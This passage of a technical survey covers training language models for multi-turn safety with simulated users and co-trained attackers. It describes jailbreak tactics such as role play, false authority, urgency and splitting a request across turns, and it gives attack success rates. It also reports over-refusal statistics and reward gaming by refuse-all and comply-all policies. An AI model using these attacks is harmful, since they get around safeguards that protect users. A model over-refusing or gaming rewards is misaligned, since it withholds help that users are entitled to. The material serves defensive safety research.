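A finer scale reduces ties, but small differences in score may be noise from the judge. Suppose four conversations score 0.90 and the fifth scores 0.91. The original GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives the fifth an advantage of 2.0, the same as if it were the only safe conversation of the five. Without the division, its advantage is 0.008.

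Trainers can look for seeds of intermediate difficulty, or make the simulated user more forceful as the policy improves. *TAD-Align*, the method in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026), also uses the spread of scores within a conversation, giving more weight to turns where the safety of the model's sampled responses varies most.

### Updating on the assistant's tokens

A finished conversation is one long row of tokens from two different writers. The update should change only the probabilities of the assistant's tokens, so the program gives each token a mask value m, which is 1 if the policy wrote the token and 0 otherwise. Leaving out clipping and the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the loss is

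$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k \sum_i m_{k,i}\, \log \pi(z_{k,i} \mid z_{k,<i})$$

where z_{k,i} is the i-th token of conversation k, and z_{k,<i} is everything before it. The user's tokens stay in the history, so they still influence the assistant's probabilities. But their own mask value is 0, so the loss does not push the policy to write them. Without the mask, a conversation that went well would also make the attacker's messages more likely, and the policy would get training in how to write manipulative requests.

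The formatted conversation no longer has separate messages, which makes it harder to tell who produced each token. To find the tokens of the newest assistant message, verl formats the conversation with and without that message and takes the difference. The marker that opens the assistant's turn stays outside the mask because the program inserts it. At the end of each rollout, verl compares the assembled tokens with a tokenization of the whole conversation and, by default, warns about any mismatch.

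This method fails when the chat format removes old reasoning, because adding a message then changes the earlier text. For such models, verl formats each new message after the same short dummy conversation, which contains no reasoning to remove. NeMo RL stores each message's role with its tokens, so the information needed for a mask is available from the start.

### Keeping the rollouts fresh

After the update, the stored conversations come from an older policy. Small changes in token probabilities can compound into a large change over a whole conversation. If a conversation has 3,000 assistant tokens and an update makes each of them 0.1% more likely, the whole conversation becomes about 20 times as likely (1.001^3000 ≈ 20), given the same user messages.

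On-policy trainers still often make several small updates from one batch, because generating new conversations takes a lot of compute. They may also start generating the next batch before the update is complete. In both cases, the model learns from stale rollouts, which an older version of it produced. GRPO's ratio and clipping limit the resulting error, but implementations usually apply them to one token at a time. This does not correct for the change in which conversation histories the model would produce, so stale rollouts have a milder form of the problem with fixed transcripts.

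Some mismatch exists even before the first update. Training systems often generate text with one program and compute updates with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. NVIDIA's *Releases* page for NeMo RL lists corrections that reweight or filter out the affected samples. It also lists a penalty for replies that reach the length limit.

### The three stages of SaFeR-Steer

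*SaFeR-Steer*, by Hu, Li and colleagues, applies the whole loop to safety. The models it trains, called students, are the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that accepts images and text. Before running the loop, Hu and colleagues build the seeds and warm-start the student with supervised training.

To build the seeds, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-VL-32B expand single questions about images into series of user messages. The benign series split an ordinary task, such as a geometry problem, into steps. The obfuscated series spread a harmful request over messages that each look harmless. The red-team series use a jailbreak strategy, such as role play, a claim to professional authority or an appeal to urgency. Hu and colleagues kept a red-team series only if it drew an at least partly harmful answer from a fixed target model. Each attack they kept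 had therefore worked at least once, but the student may resist it easily later in training.

The warm start is a form of behavior cloning, in which the student trained on replies written by Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o mini rewrote each user message to fit the conversation so far, and GPT-5.2 scored Gemini's replies. A conversation entered the training set only if its least safe reply met a safety threshold and its average helpfulness met a helpfulness threshold. The student trained for two passes on the resulting 12,934 conversations, which averaged 6.23 turns.

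The reinforcement stage uses 2,000 other conversations, averaging 7.28 turns. Hu and colleagues chose conversations whose risk depends on the history. A prompted model called the Safety Tutor receives the history, the student's latest reply and the next prepared user message. It scores the reply for safety, usefulness and accuracy about the image, and rewrites the next message to exploit the reply.

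The tutor's instructions match its attack to the type of reply the student gives. If the student simply refuses, the tutor complains that the student is too rigid and presses the same request. If the student offers a safe alternative, the tutor accepts the new topic and steers it back toward the harmful goal. If the student complies, the tutor asks for more detail. The tutor's output has no field for ending the conversation, so the number of prepared messages presumably determines when the conversation ends. The current version of the paper gives a range of 1 to 10 turns for all its datasets, while an earlier version gave 2 to 10.

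GRPO then compares five conversations per seed, using a reward that combines the worst turn with the average turn. The student makes one pass over the 2,000 seeds, producing 10,000 conversations and, at the average length, about 73,000 replies. Hu and colleagues used verl with batches of 64 and mini-batches of 2. If both numbers count seeds, the student gets 32 updates from each batch, and the last update uses conversations from a policy that is 31 updates old. Hu and colleagues describe their setup as standard GRPO, but the loss printed in the paper has no ratio or clipping to limit the effect of these outdated conversations.

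### What each stage contributed

Hu and colleagues tested the models on 3,227 held-out conversations of 1 to 10 turns, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. The table shows the share of conversations, or of single questions, that passed the test. "Warm start" means the supervised stage alone.

| 7-billion-parameter model | Original (%) | Warm start (%) | Warm start and GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn safety | 24.66 | 50.31 | 64.89 |
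| Multi-turn helpfulness | 46.48 | 66.86 | 72.35 |
| Single-turn safety | 56.21 | 83.64 | 87.89 |
| Single-turn helpfulness | 60.32 | 72.83 | 77.40 |

Multi-turn safety rose by 40.2 points. The warm start contributed 25.7 points and the reinforcement stage 14.6, a little over a third. The reinforcement stage's effect on safety ranged from 3.4 to 24.0 points across the five parts of the test. It contributed only about a fifth of the gain in multi-turn helpfulness. The reinforcement stage also added new data and more training, so we cannot attribute all of its gain to on-policy learning.

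For the smaller model, Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the method. The table gives averages over the five parts of the test.

| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | Multi-turn safety (%) | Multi-turn helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 27.1 |
| GRPO without the warm start | 24.5 | 42.2 |
| Warm start only | 41.6 | 57.6 |
| Warm start and GRPO, no adaptive follow-ups | 50.1 | 63.6 |
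| Warm start and GRPO, adaptive follow-ups | 55.6 | 70.3 |

The fourth row is the most relevant to the case for simulated users. There, the student still writes all of its own replies, but the tutor does not adapt the next message to them, so the user messages are presumably the prepared ones. Reinforcement in this condition adds 8.5 safety points to the warm start, and letting the user react adds another 5.5, so most of the benefit came without a reactive user. These figures use an average safety score of 50.09 for the fourth row, calculated from its five scores. The paper reports the average as 51.09, which would reduce the gain from the reactive user to 4.5 points.

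Reinforcement learning without the warm start reached only 24.5%, well below the warm start alone. One explanation is that when a model almost always fails, many groups have identical low scores and contain no successes to reinforce. The warm start gives the model some successes to build on.

Hu and colleagues also trained the smaller model on single-turn data. The supervised stage raised its multi-turn safety score to 21.8%, and adding GRPO lowered it to 17.1%. This is evidence against relying on single-turn training, but the same process of expanding single questions produced both the multi-turn training data and most of the test, which gave models trained on that data an advantage.

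With the 7-billion-parameter model, SaFeR-VLM, an earlier method that trains on single-turn data, scored 55.2% on multi-turn safety. That is higher than the multi-turn warm start (50.3%) but lower than the full method (64.9%).

### What counts as safe in the test

The original model passed 24.66% of conversations for safety, but the ones it failed may include some in which it never behaved harmfully. Hu and colleagues' test judge scores each reply from −3 to 3, and a conversation passes for safety if its replies average at least 2.8. A bare refusal gets 0, so a ten-turn conversation with one bare refusal fails even if the other nine replies all get 3, because the average is then 2.7.

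The tutor also gives a plain, firm refusal 8 out of 10 for safety and reserves 10 for a refusal that offers a safe alternative and ends with a question. Some of the gain from reinforcement may therefore come from students that already refused and learned to add an alternative. This may be an improvement for users, but it is different from giving fewer harmful answers. Passing is still demanding, since no reply in a conversation of up to ten turns can score below 1.

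The tutor's rubric also has no safety score for answering a harmless question, and all of its highest scores describe refusals. This may do little harm with risky seeds, but it could encourage over-refusal in a training set with many benign seeds.

### One model as opponent and judge

The Safety Tutor scores a reply and writes the next attack in the same output. This saves a model call, and the attack can use the diagnosis behind the score. But a scoring mistake can then affect both the reward and the next attack. Suppose the student describes a dangerous procedure in general terms and the tutor mistakes this for a safe alternative. The student gets a high reward, and the tutor follows its instructions for responding to a successful refusal when it should ask for the missing details, so the conversation may never expose the leak.

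Because the tutor both writes the attacks and judges the replies, it can also train the student only on harms that it can elicit and detect. A separate judge might catch some of the harmful replies that the tutor elicits but fails to detect.

The student might also learn to influence the tutor's next message. The tutor builds its follow-up on the alternative topic the student offers, so the student could get more reward by offering topics that are hard to turn back toward harm. That might be good behavior in general, or it might work only against this tutor.

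Hu and colleagues used a different model, GPT-5-nano, as the test judge, which makes it less likely that the results just reflect the tutor's errors. The tutor also does not train on its own results, so it is not rewarded for giving generous scores or writing easy attacks. A stronger check would be to have a second judge score some training conversations and measure how often it disagrees with the tutor, especially on replies the tutor scored highly.

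### Use by AI developers

Hu and colleagues are university researchers who worked with small open models, so their results do not show how commercial developers train. Multi-turn test results do not show this either, because they measure the behavior of the finished model. A developer could in principle match Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, by training on stored conversations. NVIDIA's code lets developers train against a simulated user, but that is not evidence that NVIDIA has trained its own models for safety this way.

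## Simulated users who push back, escalate or attack

People argue with an assistant for different reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. If all the simulated users in training are attackers, a policy can earn a high reward by treating every complaint as an attack.

### Four kinds of user

A safety loop needs at least four kinds of simulated user.

| User | Example | What the assistant should learn |
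|---|---|---|
| Insists after a correct refusal | Says their job depends on the false doctor's letter | Keep to the refusal and keep offering legitimate help |
| Objects to a mistaken refusal | Asks how to kill a Linux process, gets a refusal, and explains that a process is a running program | Admit the mistake and answer |
| Escalates | Starts with general questions about medical certificates and moves step by step toward a forged one | Judge each request together with what the assistant has already supplied |
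| Is harmless throughout | Wants help with several drafts of a message about a real illness | Keep helping, however long the conversation or sensitive the subject |

Insistent users and users with a valid objection both complain about refusals, so the mix of the two matters. If 90% of the simulated users who complain want something harmful, a policy that never reverses a refusal responds correctly 90% of the time, regardless of the complaint's content. With an even split, a policy that never reverses a refusal and one that always does are each right only half the time, and a policy has to use the complaint's content to do better.

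The assistant should look for new information that changes the right answer. The explanation about Linux does, and the assistant can check it against the original request. The user's fear of losing their job does not make the doctor's letter true. Claims the assistant cannot check, such as a user's profession, are harder to handle, and the right response depends on how much harm would follow if the claim were false. Both honest and dishonest simulated users should make such claims, because if only attackers make them, the policy may learn to treat the claim itself as a sign of an attack.

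Similarly, some conversations that open like an escalation should stay harmless to the end. Otherwise the policy can learn to refuse the first general question about medical certificates. The judge should use the goal in the seed to identify which kind of user is in the conversation, but the assistant has to infer this from the conversation itself.

### Opponents that plan and opponents that react

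A simulated attacker can write all its messages before the conversation starts, or write each one after reading the latest reply. Let ρ be the attacker, o its goal, p_k its k-th message and r_k the assistant's reply. Then

$$\text{planned: } (p_1,\dots,p_K) \sim \rho(\cdot \mid o) \qquad\quad \text{reactive: } p_k \sim \rho(\cdot \mid o, p_1, r_1, \dots, p_{k-1}, r_{k-1})$$

Planned messages suit GRPO because every conversation in a group can use the same user messages, so differences in score come from the assistant or from noise in the judge. But planned messages, like stored ones, do not change with the assistant's replies. A reactive attacker can respond to a partial concession by asking for the rest, which lets the assistant learn what the concession led to.

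*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared its reactive attacker with SEMA, an earlier attacker that plans every message in advance. Both started from Qwen2.5-14B and targeted GPT-4.1. On AdvBench, the collection of harmful goals used to train both attackers, SEMA succeeded 92.5% of the time and the reactive attacker 90.0%. On HarmBench, a different collection, the reactive attacker led by 91.0% to 84.5%. It also led on HarmBench by 9 to 10.5 points against three other models that it had not been trained against. This fits the idea that reacting helps an attacker with unfamiliar goals, but the two attackers were also trained differently.

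These figures measure the strength of the attack. *SaFeR-Steer* gives more direct evidence of the effect on the assistant in training. In its ablation, a reactive user raised multi-turn safety by about five points.

### Prompted, frozen and co-trained opponents

The simplest opponent is a script or a general-purpose model with instructions. It can play all four kinds of user, and a developer can change its behavior by editing the instructions, but its attacks may be weak. In conversations of up to five turns against GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-14B with attack instructions succeeded on 60.0% of HarmBench goals before it was trained as an attacker and 91.0% afterward. Removing a model's tendency to refuse did not match the effect of this training. With the same kind of instructions, the multi-turn attackers that Bullwinkel and colleagues built from uncensored models succeeded on between 11.5% and 55.0%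 of the goals.

A developer can instead train a red-team model first and then freeze it. The assistant faces stronger attacks from the start, but it may learn to resist only that attacker's methods. Co-training updates the attacker too, which pushes it toward new attacks once the old ones stop working.

Co-training can also fail if the attacker turns a harmful goal into a harmless question, because the assistant then gets credit for answering it safely. The attacker might also refuse to attack at all. Most of the systems below therefore reward the attacker for preserving the original intent.

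Many real attacks take several turns, but the best-documented co-training systems use a single attack followed by a single answer. These systems provide evidence about how to build an opponent, but only indirect evidence about training on conversations.

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

Self-RedTeam uses a single model as both attacker and defender. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

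The attacker rewrites a seed prompt without changing its intent. The goal is to make a harmful prompt look more innocent and a harmless one more suspicious. The same model then answers the rewritten prompt under different instructions, without seeing the attacker's reasoning. The WildGuard classifier labels whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

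The defender earns reward for avoiding harmful answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the opposite reward, so it also earns reward when the defender refuses a harmless request. Because both roles share one set of weights but have opposite rewards, Liu and colleagues normalize the advantages separately for each role. Half of the seed prompts go straight to the defender unchanged.

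Liu and colleagues proved that the defender answers every prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The proof assumes that an unsafe answer scores −1 and a refusal scores at least 0. The defender must average at least 0 at equilibrium, because otherwise it could do better by refusing everything. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could lower the defender's average to −1 by sending only that prompt, so the two strategies would not be at equilibrium.

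The theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means safe according to the reward model. A defender that refused every request would also satisfy the theorem's conclusion, so preventing over-refusal depends on the rest of the reward and on the harmless seeds.

Self-play reduced attack success more than training on fixed attacks did. The usual test in this literature is WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. Attack success against Qwen2.5-14B was 74.2% before training, 50.5% after training the defender on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. Both trained versions also learned from ordinary examples that preserve conversational quality. On XSTest, a set of safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, the model answered 96.9% of prompts after training on fixed attacks and 96.3% after self-play.

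Sharing weights between the attacker and defender saves memory, but Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that a model that can be instructed to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender. They also warn that the two roles can interfere with each other, for example when safety training makes the attacker refuse to attack.

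### AdvGame: two models and preferences

In AdvGame, the system that Paulus and colleagues built, the attacker and defender are separate models. Both learn from comparisons between pairs. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The attacker writes two versions of the same seed prompt.
2. The defender writes two replies to each version.
3. For each version, a judge chooses the better reply, which gives the defender a preference pair. The judge then compares the two versions by looking at the better reply to each, which gives the attacker a pair.
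4. Both models get an online form of the DPO update.

The better reply to a harmless seed is the more helpful one, and the better reply to a harmful seed is the one that deflects better, by giving safe information on a related subject. The attacker's objective is the reverse in both cases. If only one version keeps the seed's meaning, that version wins automatically.

In AdvGame, the attacker's objective differs slightly from the negative of the defender's. If their rewards were exactly opposite, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good deflection. Instead, the attacker gains nothing from gibberish and has to make harmful requests look acceptable or acceptable requests look harmful.

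Paulus and colleagues generate new text with a moving average of recent model weights, so the data are slightly off-policy. When they used only the current weights, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5%, the largest effect in their ablations. Replacing the judge's comparisons with separate scores for each reply raised it to 30.8%. They suggest that strictly on-policy training overfits to recent changes in the models. Nearly on-policy data therefore seem to have been enough here, and averaging made training more stable.

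A version of AdvGame that used GRPO and scores was unstable in training and had an attack success rate of 22.3%. Paulus and colleagues did not conclude that GRPO was unsuitable in general, and Bullwinkel and colleagues then tried to make GRPO work.

### AdvGRPO: alternating updates

AdvGRPO also trains two models, but only one at a time. The attacker trains for ten steps against a frozen defender, then the defender trains for ten steps against a frozen attacker. GPT-4.1 scores the results, and AdvGRPO normalizes each kind of reward separately before combining them. Half of the goals in each defender batch are harmful and half are harmless. The attacker doesn't rewrite the harmless requests, so it can't make them look suspicious.

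As Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method, each rollout in a group reruns the attack, so replies in the same group may answer attacks of different difficulty. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating one attack and sampling several replies to it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained some attackers to hold conversations, but every defender for which they report results learned from single-turn attacks. They report that WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 85.9% of the time against the base defender, Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 95.6% of harmless XSTest prompts. The corresponding figures were 41.1% and 82.8% after training with Self-RedTeam, 8.5% and 81.2% with AdvGame, and 21.2% and 93.6% with AdvGRPO using a 14-billion-parameter attacker. AdvGRPO thus appears to make the defender less safe than AdvGame does, but to leave it refusing far fewer harmless requests.

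Much of that contrast comes from differences in measurement. Bullwinkel and colleagues took the numbers for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame from Paulus and colleagues, who used a different judge. With that judge, the untrained model had an attack success rate of 69.6% and an XSTest score of 82.4%. The next table compares each defender with the base model under the same evaluation.

| Defender | WildJailbreak attack success (%) | XSTest compliance (%) | Harmless WildJailbreak compliance (%) |
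|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 69.6 → 41.1 | 82.4 → 82.8 | 100.0 → 98.4 |
| AdvGame | 69.6 → 8.5 | 82.4 → 81.2 | 100.0 → 94.4 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 85.9 → 31.7 | 95.6 → 95.6 | 99.2 → 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 85.9 → 21.2 | 95.6 → 93.6 | 99.2 → 88.8 |

XSTest compliance fell by 1.2 points with AdvGame and 2.0 with AdvGRPO using the larger attacker, so this result doesn't suggest that AdvGRPO is better at avoiding over-refusal. On harmless prompts written to look like attacks, AdvGame lost 5.6 points and AdvGRPO lost 10.4. AdvGame reduced attack success by 88% relative to its starting value, compared with 75% for AdvGRPO. A different judge could change these percentages, and each AdvGRPO row comes from a single training run.

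### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

In AdvGame, training the attacker to do more than follow the required format helped. When Paulus and colleagues trained it only to follow the format, attack success on WildJailbreak was 16.6%, compared with 8.5% for the full system. The difference on HarmBench was much smaller, at 5.1% compared with 4.7%.

*GPT-Red* (2026) compared attackers for training models to resist prompt injection, in which planted text is meant to make a model follow the wrong instructions. The attackers were frozen models with instructions, frozen models that could also test and refine attacks on the defender, and models that learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the self-play attackers improved fastest and ended up the most robust. Prompt injection is a different problem from a manipulative user, but the comparison isolates the effect of the choice of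 attacker unusually well.

MAGIC gave a different result. It trains separate models in alternation with GRPO, and Wen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B against weaker opponents.

| Opponent in training | WildJailbreak attack success (%) | Harmless WildJailbreak compliance (%) | XSTest compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no safety training added | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 |
| None, only plain harmful prompts | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 |
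| Ordinary model with no attack training | 8.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 |
| Frozen trained attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 |
| Co-trained attacker | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 |

Of the four trained defenders, attacks succeeded most often against the one trained with the co-trained attacker, but it also best preserved helpfulness across the two harmless tests. The attacker in MAGIC gains reward when the defender refuses a harmless request, so a stronger attacker may supply requests that are harder to recognize as harmless. This would teach the defender to make finer distinctions. On these numbers, whether co-training made the model safer depends on how much refusal a developer would accept.

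### Why a weak attacker teaches little

If the defender already handles nearly every attack, most groups of replies have almost identical scores and give GRPO little to learn from.

Early in co-training, the defender has the easier task because it can refuse clumsy attacks without learning much, while the attacker has to find an attack that works. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the defender dominate when both models started untrained. Their curriculum avoids this by first training the attacker alone on single-turn attacks.

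The test of the curriculum used three random seeds per condition. Attack success on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8% with the curriculum and 32.1% without it. Attack success was also higher without the curriculum on the three other safety tests, while XSTest compliance barely changed. But the standard deviation on WildJailbreak was 5.4 points with the curriculum and 16.9 without it, so the 10.3-point difference is about one standard error. The curriculum may mainly prevent occasional bad runs, but three seeds are too few to be sure.

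The larger attacker also produced a safer defender than the smaller one did. Attacks on that defender succeeded 21.2% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the other, but it refused more of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

### When the model almost never refuses

An attacker can also be too strong, which leaves GRPO with no refusals to reinforce. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) started with 800 rewritten harmful requests and tried to train Llama-3.1-8B to refuse attacks that it had refused 0% of the time.

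They sampled six replies to each prompt. If the true chance of a refusal were 1%, about 6% of prompts would get at least one refusal, or roughly 47 of the 800 on each pass. GRPO gives these rare refusals a lot of weight, but at first most of the computation teaches the model nothing. The other 800 training prompts were plain harmful requests, nearly all of which the model already refused. These prompts mostly taught it to write better refusals.

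After GRPO, the model refused 48% of the rewrites. Markasserithodi and colleagues then sampled many replies at a high temperature, which makes unusual replies more likely, and kept the best refusal for each prompt. If the model produced no refusal for a prompt, another model wrote one. Finally, they used supervised training on these refusals, refusals of plain harmful requests, and an equal share of ordinary helpful answers. This approach uses reinforcement learning to find some good behavior and then supervised training to make it reliable, whereas *SaFeR-Steer* starts with supervised training and follows it with reinforcement learning.

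CHASE reduced the average harmfulness score by 43.2% across five kinds of attack that the defender had not trained on. Two further rounds of attacker and defender training brought the reduction to 76.0%. After the first round, the model refused none of 100 ordinary harmless instructions, but it complied with only 44.4% of safe XSTest prompts. Liu and colleagues, using a different judge, measured 92.4% compliance for the untrained model. The CHASE model's compliance ranged from 96% on questions about public figures to 8% on a group of harmless questions that resembled the training attacks in form, apparently because it had learned to refuse a style of request as well as a harmful purpose.

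The GRPO stage contained no harmless prompts. Markasserithodi and colleagues reasoned that the base model already answered these well and would stay helpful if they froze its original weights and trained only a small add-on. The XSTest result makes this doubtful. Ordinary instructions in the last stage were evidently not enough to teach the model to tell an attack from a harmless request that looks like one.

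### Why attackers repeat themselves

Reinforcement learning rewards an attacker for success, and one reliable approach is enough. Suppose it uses approach A with probability p and approach B otherwise, and these succeed with probabilities a and b. Its average success is pa + (1 − p)b. If θ is the log-odds of choosing A, then

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\big[\,p\,a + (1-p)\,b\,\big] = p(1-p)(a-b)$$

If attack A works 80% of the time and attack B 75%, every update tends to make A more common until the attacker hardly uses B, because the objective doesn't reward it for keeping an alternative.

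Co-training can reverse this push, because the defender may learn to resist A until B works better. But recovery is slow once B has become rare. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the attacker uses A and B equally and about 0.01 when it uses A 99% of the time, so recovery is about 25 times slower for the same difference in success. Most groups will also contain no example of B.

Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6. *GPT-Red* likewise found that attackers trained on their own did well mainly against the defender they had trained against. Its main self-play runs used a varied collection of defenders.

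Bullwinkel and colleagues also report collapse in AdvGRPO, but their controlled measurements used an attacker trained alone against a fixed GPT-4.1. They tried two ways to make the attacker's choice of tokens less predictable. One reduced attack success from 83.9% to 73.4% and mostly changed the wording. The other had little effect on success or variety. Token-level randomness can produce many phrasings of one idea, so they suggest, but did not test, rewarding new strategies directly or giving the attacker several sets of instructions.

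A defender trained against a narrow range of attacks is likely to remain vulnerable to others. AdvGRPO's best defender gave harmful answers to 1.7% of WildGuardTest prompts but to 24.0% of prompts in a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online. Markasserithodi and colleagues tested the effect of the training attacks more directly by repeating their procedure with stored attacks from an existing method, PAIR. The new defender reduced harm from PAIR attacks by 87% and 72% on two sets of goals, but its average reduction across all five attack types was 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for the defender trained on CHASE attacks.

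### From single attacks to conversations

Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, MAGIC, CHASE and the reported AdvGRPO defenders all learned from exchanges with one attack and one answer. Because each exchange ends with that answer, the training never includes a user who insists after a refusal or objects to a mistaken one.

| System | Opponent while the defender trains | Length of exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Same model in the other role | One attack, one answer |
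| AdvGame | Separate model, updated in the same iteration | One attack, one answer |
| MAGIC | Separate model, updated in alternation | One attack, one answer |
| AdvGRPO, reported defenders | Separate model, updated in alternation | One attack, one answer |
| CHASE | Successful attacks from a separately trained model | One attack, one answer |
| SaFeR-Steer | Prompted model that does not learn | Whole conversation |

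MAGIC's training game ends after the defender's first answer, although Wen and colleagues call it multi-turn. They tested the trained model against X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns. With ten strategies available for each goal, X-Teaming succeeded on 94.9% of goals before training and 85.4% afterwards. On the single-turn attacks in WildGuardTest, the same training cut the attack success rate from 36.5% to 2.3%. In a separate X-Teaming test, Self-RedTeam reduced attack success from 88% to 80% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 76% to 66% for the 14-billion-parameter version. Some protection carries over to multi-turn attacks, but much less than the single-turn results suggest.

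Other systems train over several turns. The earlier MTSA uses preference optimization. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a defender with GRPO on whole dialogues in which the user is either attacking or harmless. In *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), an attacker and defender hold whole conversations and both learn through GRPO. They share one frozen model, but each has its own adapter, a small set of added trainable weights. This keeps most of the memory savings of a shared model, and updates to one role don't directly change the other.

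The judge in *Reflections and Fragments* also distinguishes a successful defense from an attack that failed because the attacker drifted from its harmful goal. This distinction matters more in long conversations, where the attacker has more turns to drift. Without it, a defender could look safer because the attacker had stopped asking for anything harmful.

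## What is rewarded, and how the reward gets gamed

The safety reward is 1 if the reply contains nothing harmful, and the helpfulness reward is 1 if the user gets what they asked for. A model can earn a perfect score by refusing every request if only safety is rewarded, or by complying with every request if only helpfulness is. The table gives both rewards for three simple policies.

| Policy | Harmful user: safety | Harmful user: helpfulness | Harmless user: safety | Harmless user: helpfulness |
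|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always comply | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discriminate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the trainer simply adds the safety and helpfulness rewards, an assistant that always complies scores as well as one that refuses only harmful users. With one harmful and one harmless user, both earn 3, while an assistant that always refuses earns 2. Always complying scores this high because the assistant gets credit for helping the harmful user. The trainer therefore has to count helpfulness only when the user's goal is harmless. Always complying then earns 2, while refusing only the harmful user still earns 3.

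The assistant cannot see the user's goal, so it has to act on a probability. Let p be the probability, given the history, that the user's goal is harmful, and let w be the weight of the safety reward. Refusing always earns w. Complying earns w + 1 if the user is harmless and nothing otherwise, so it is the better choice when

$$(1-p)(w+1) > w, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p < \frac{1}{w+1}$$

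With equal weights, the assistant should comply whenever the user is more likely harmless than harmful. With a safety weight of w = 9, it should refuse once p, the probability that the user is harmful, reaches 10%. A heavier safety weight only lowers the probability at which the model refuses, and does not make it better at telling users apart.

### Harmless conversations in the batch

The mix of training conversations affects both p and how a policy responds to complaints about refusals. Trainers therefore include harmless conversations in each batch, where they often make up half the total.

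Training on equal numbers of attacks and ordinary conversations does not by itself prevent over-refusal. *ShallowDefend* used this mix, drawing the ordinary conversations from UltraChat and matching the two halves in length and surface form. Both trained models became much safer, but they also refused far more of the safe prompts in XSTest and in a similar test, XSB.

| Model | Multi-turn safety (%) | XSTest refusals (%) | XSB refusals (%) |
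|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9 → 90.4 | 10.0 → 20.4 | 30.0 → 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.1 → 93.4 | 7.2 → 26.4 | 15.6 → 56.8 |

As in CHASE, ordinary conversations were not enough, probably because few of them contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a model can tell the two halves of the batch apart by topic.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning environment with a broader mix of harmless, gray-area and harmful tasks. The judge receives the earlier conversation in multi-turn tasks and the intent behind the attack in jailbreak tasks. With the same data and method, increasing the model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut over-refusal by a relative 48.7%. The pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%, presumably a small loss of safety.

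### Inferring what the user wants

In *Robust Critics*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) make guessing the user's goal a separate step. Before each reply, the assistant writes five hypotheses about what the user wants. A critic, a small network that predicts future reward, scores them, and the system draws one at random, favoring high scores. The assistant then writes five candidate replies based on that hypothesis, and the system chooses one the same way, using a second critic.

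The reward follows the corrected scheme above with equal weights. A guard model gives 1 for a safe reply to any user, and a language-model judge gives another 1 for satisfying a harmless request. The simulator knows from the dataset whether the user's goal is harmful. If s is the history, z the hypothesis and r the reward, the first critic Q learns to match the target

$$r(s,z) + \gamma\,Q(s',z')$$

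where s′ and z′ are the history and hypothesis at the next turn, and γ is 0.99. Because the target includes the critic's estimate for the next turn, a hypothesis that leads to a harmful answer three turns later gradually loses value. During training, Belaire and colleagues also add two fixed hypotheses at each turn, one that the user is benign and one that the user is malicious.

Training changes only the critics, while the assistant's weights stay frozen. The experiments show that inferring intent can improve safety without much refusal, but not what would happen if the assistant itself trained on this reward. The next table gives results for conversations in which simulated attackers began with vague questions and escalated. GPT-5.4-mini wrote all the assistant's text, and Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, supplied the critics.

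| System | Medical attacks resisted (%) | Harmless medical requests completed (%) | WildJailbreak attacks resisted (%) | Harmless WildJailbreak requests completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 45.9 | 99.0 | 48.3 | 98.0 |
| With medium reasoning | 50.0 | 99.4 | 50.8 | 97.9 |
| With ordinary critics | 58.1 | 96.0 | 61.3 | 98.5 |
| With robust critics | 75.5 | 96.2 | 71.3 | 98.5 |

When Zephyr also wrote the replies, the robust version resisted 62.5% of the medical attacks and completed 95.0% of the harmless requests. An adversarially trained Zephyr model resisted slightly more attacks, 65.0%, but completed only 80.0% of the harmless requests. The main comparison leaves out Zephyr without critics, so the GPT-5.4-mini results are better evidence of what the critics add.

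The robust version scores each hypothesis as βQ − (1 − β)δ, where δ is a second critic's estimate of the total amount by which the reward exceeds the lowest reward among each turn's hypotheses. Belaire and colleagues set β to 0.2. The lowest reward is the same for every hypothesis at the current turn, so a hypothesis's own immediate reward has a weight of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 in the score. As printed, the formula therefore favors hypotheses with lower immediate reward. The sign may be an error in the paper, since the system performed well.

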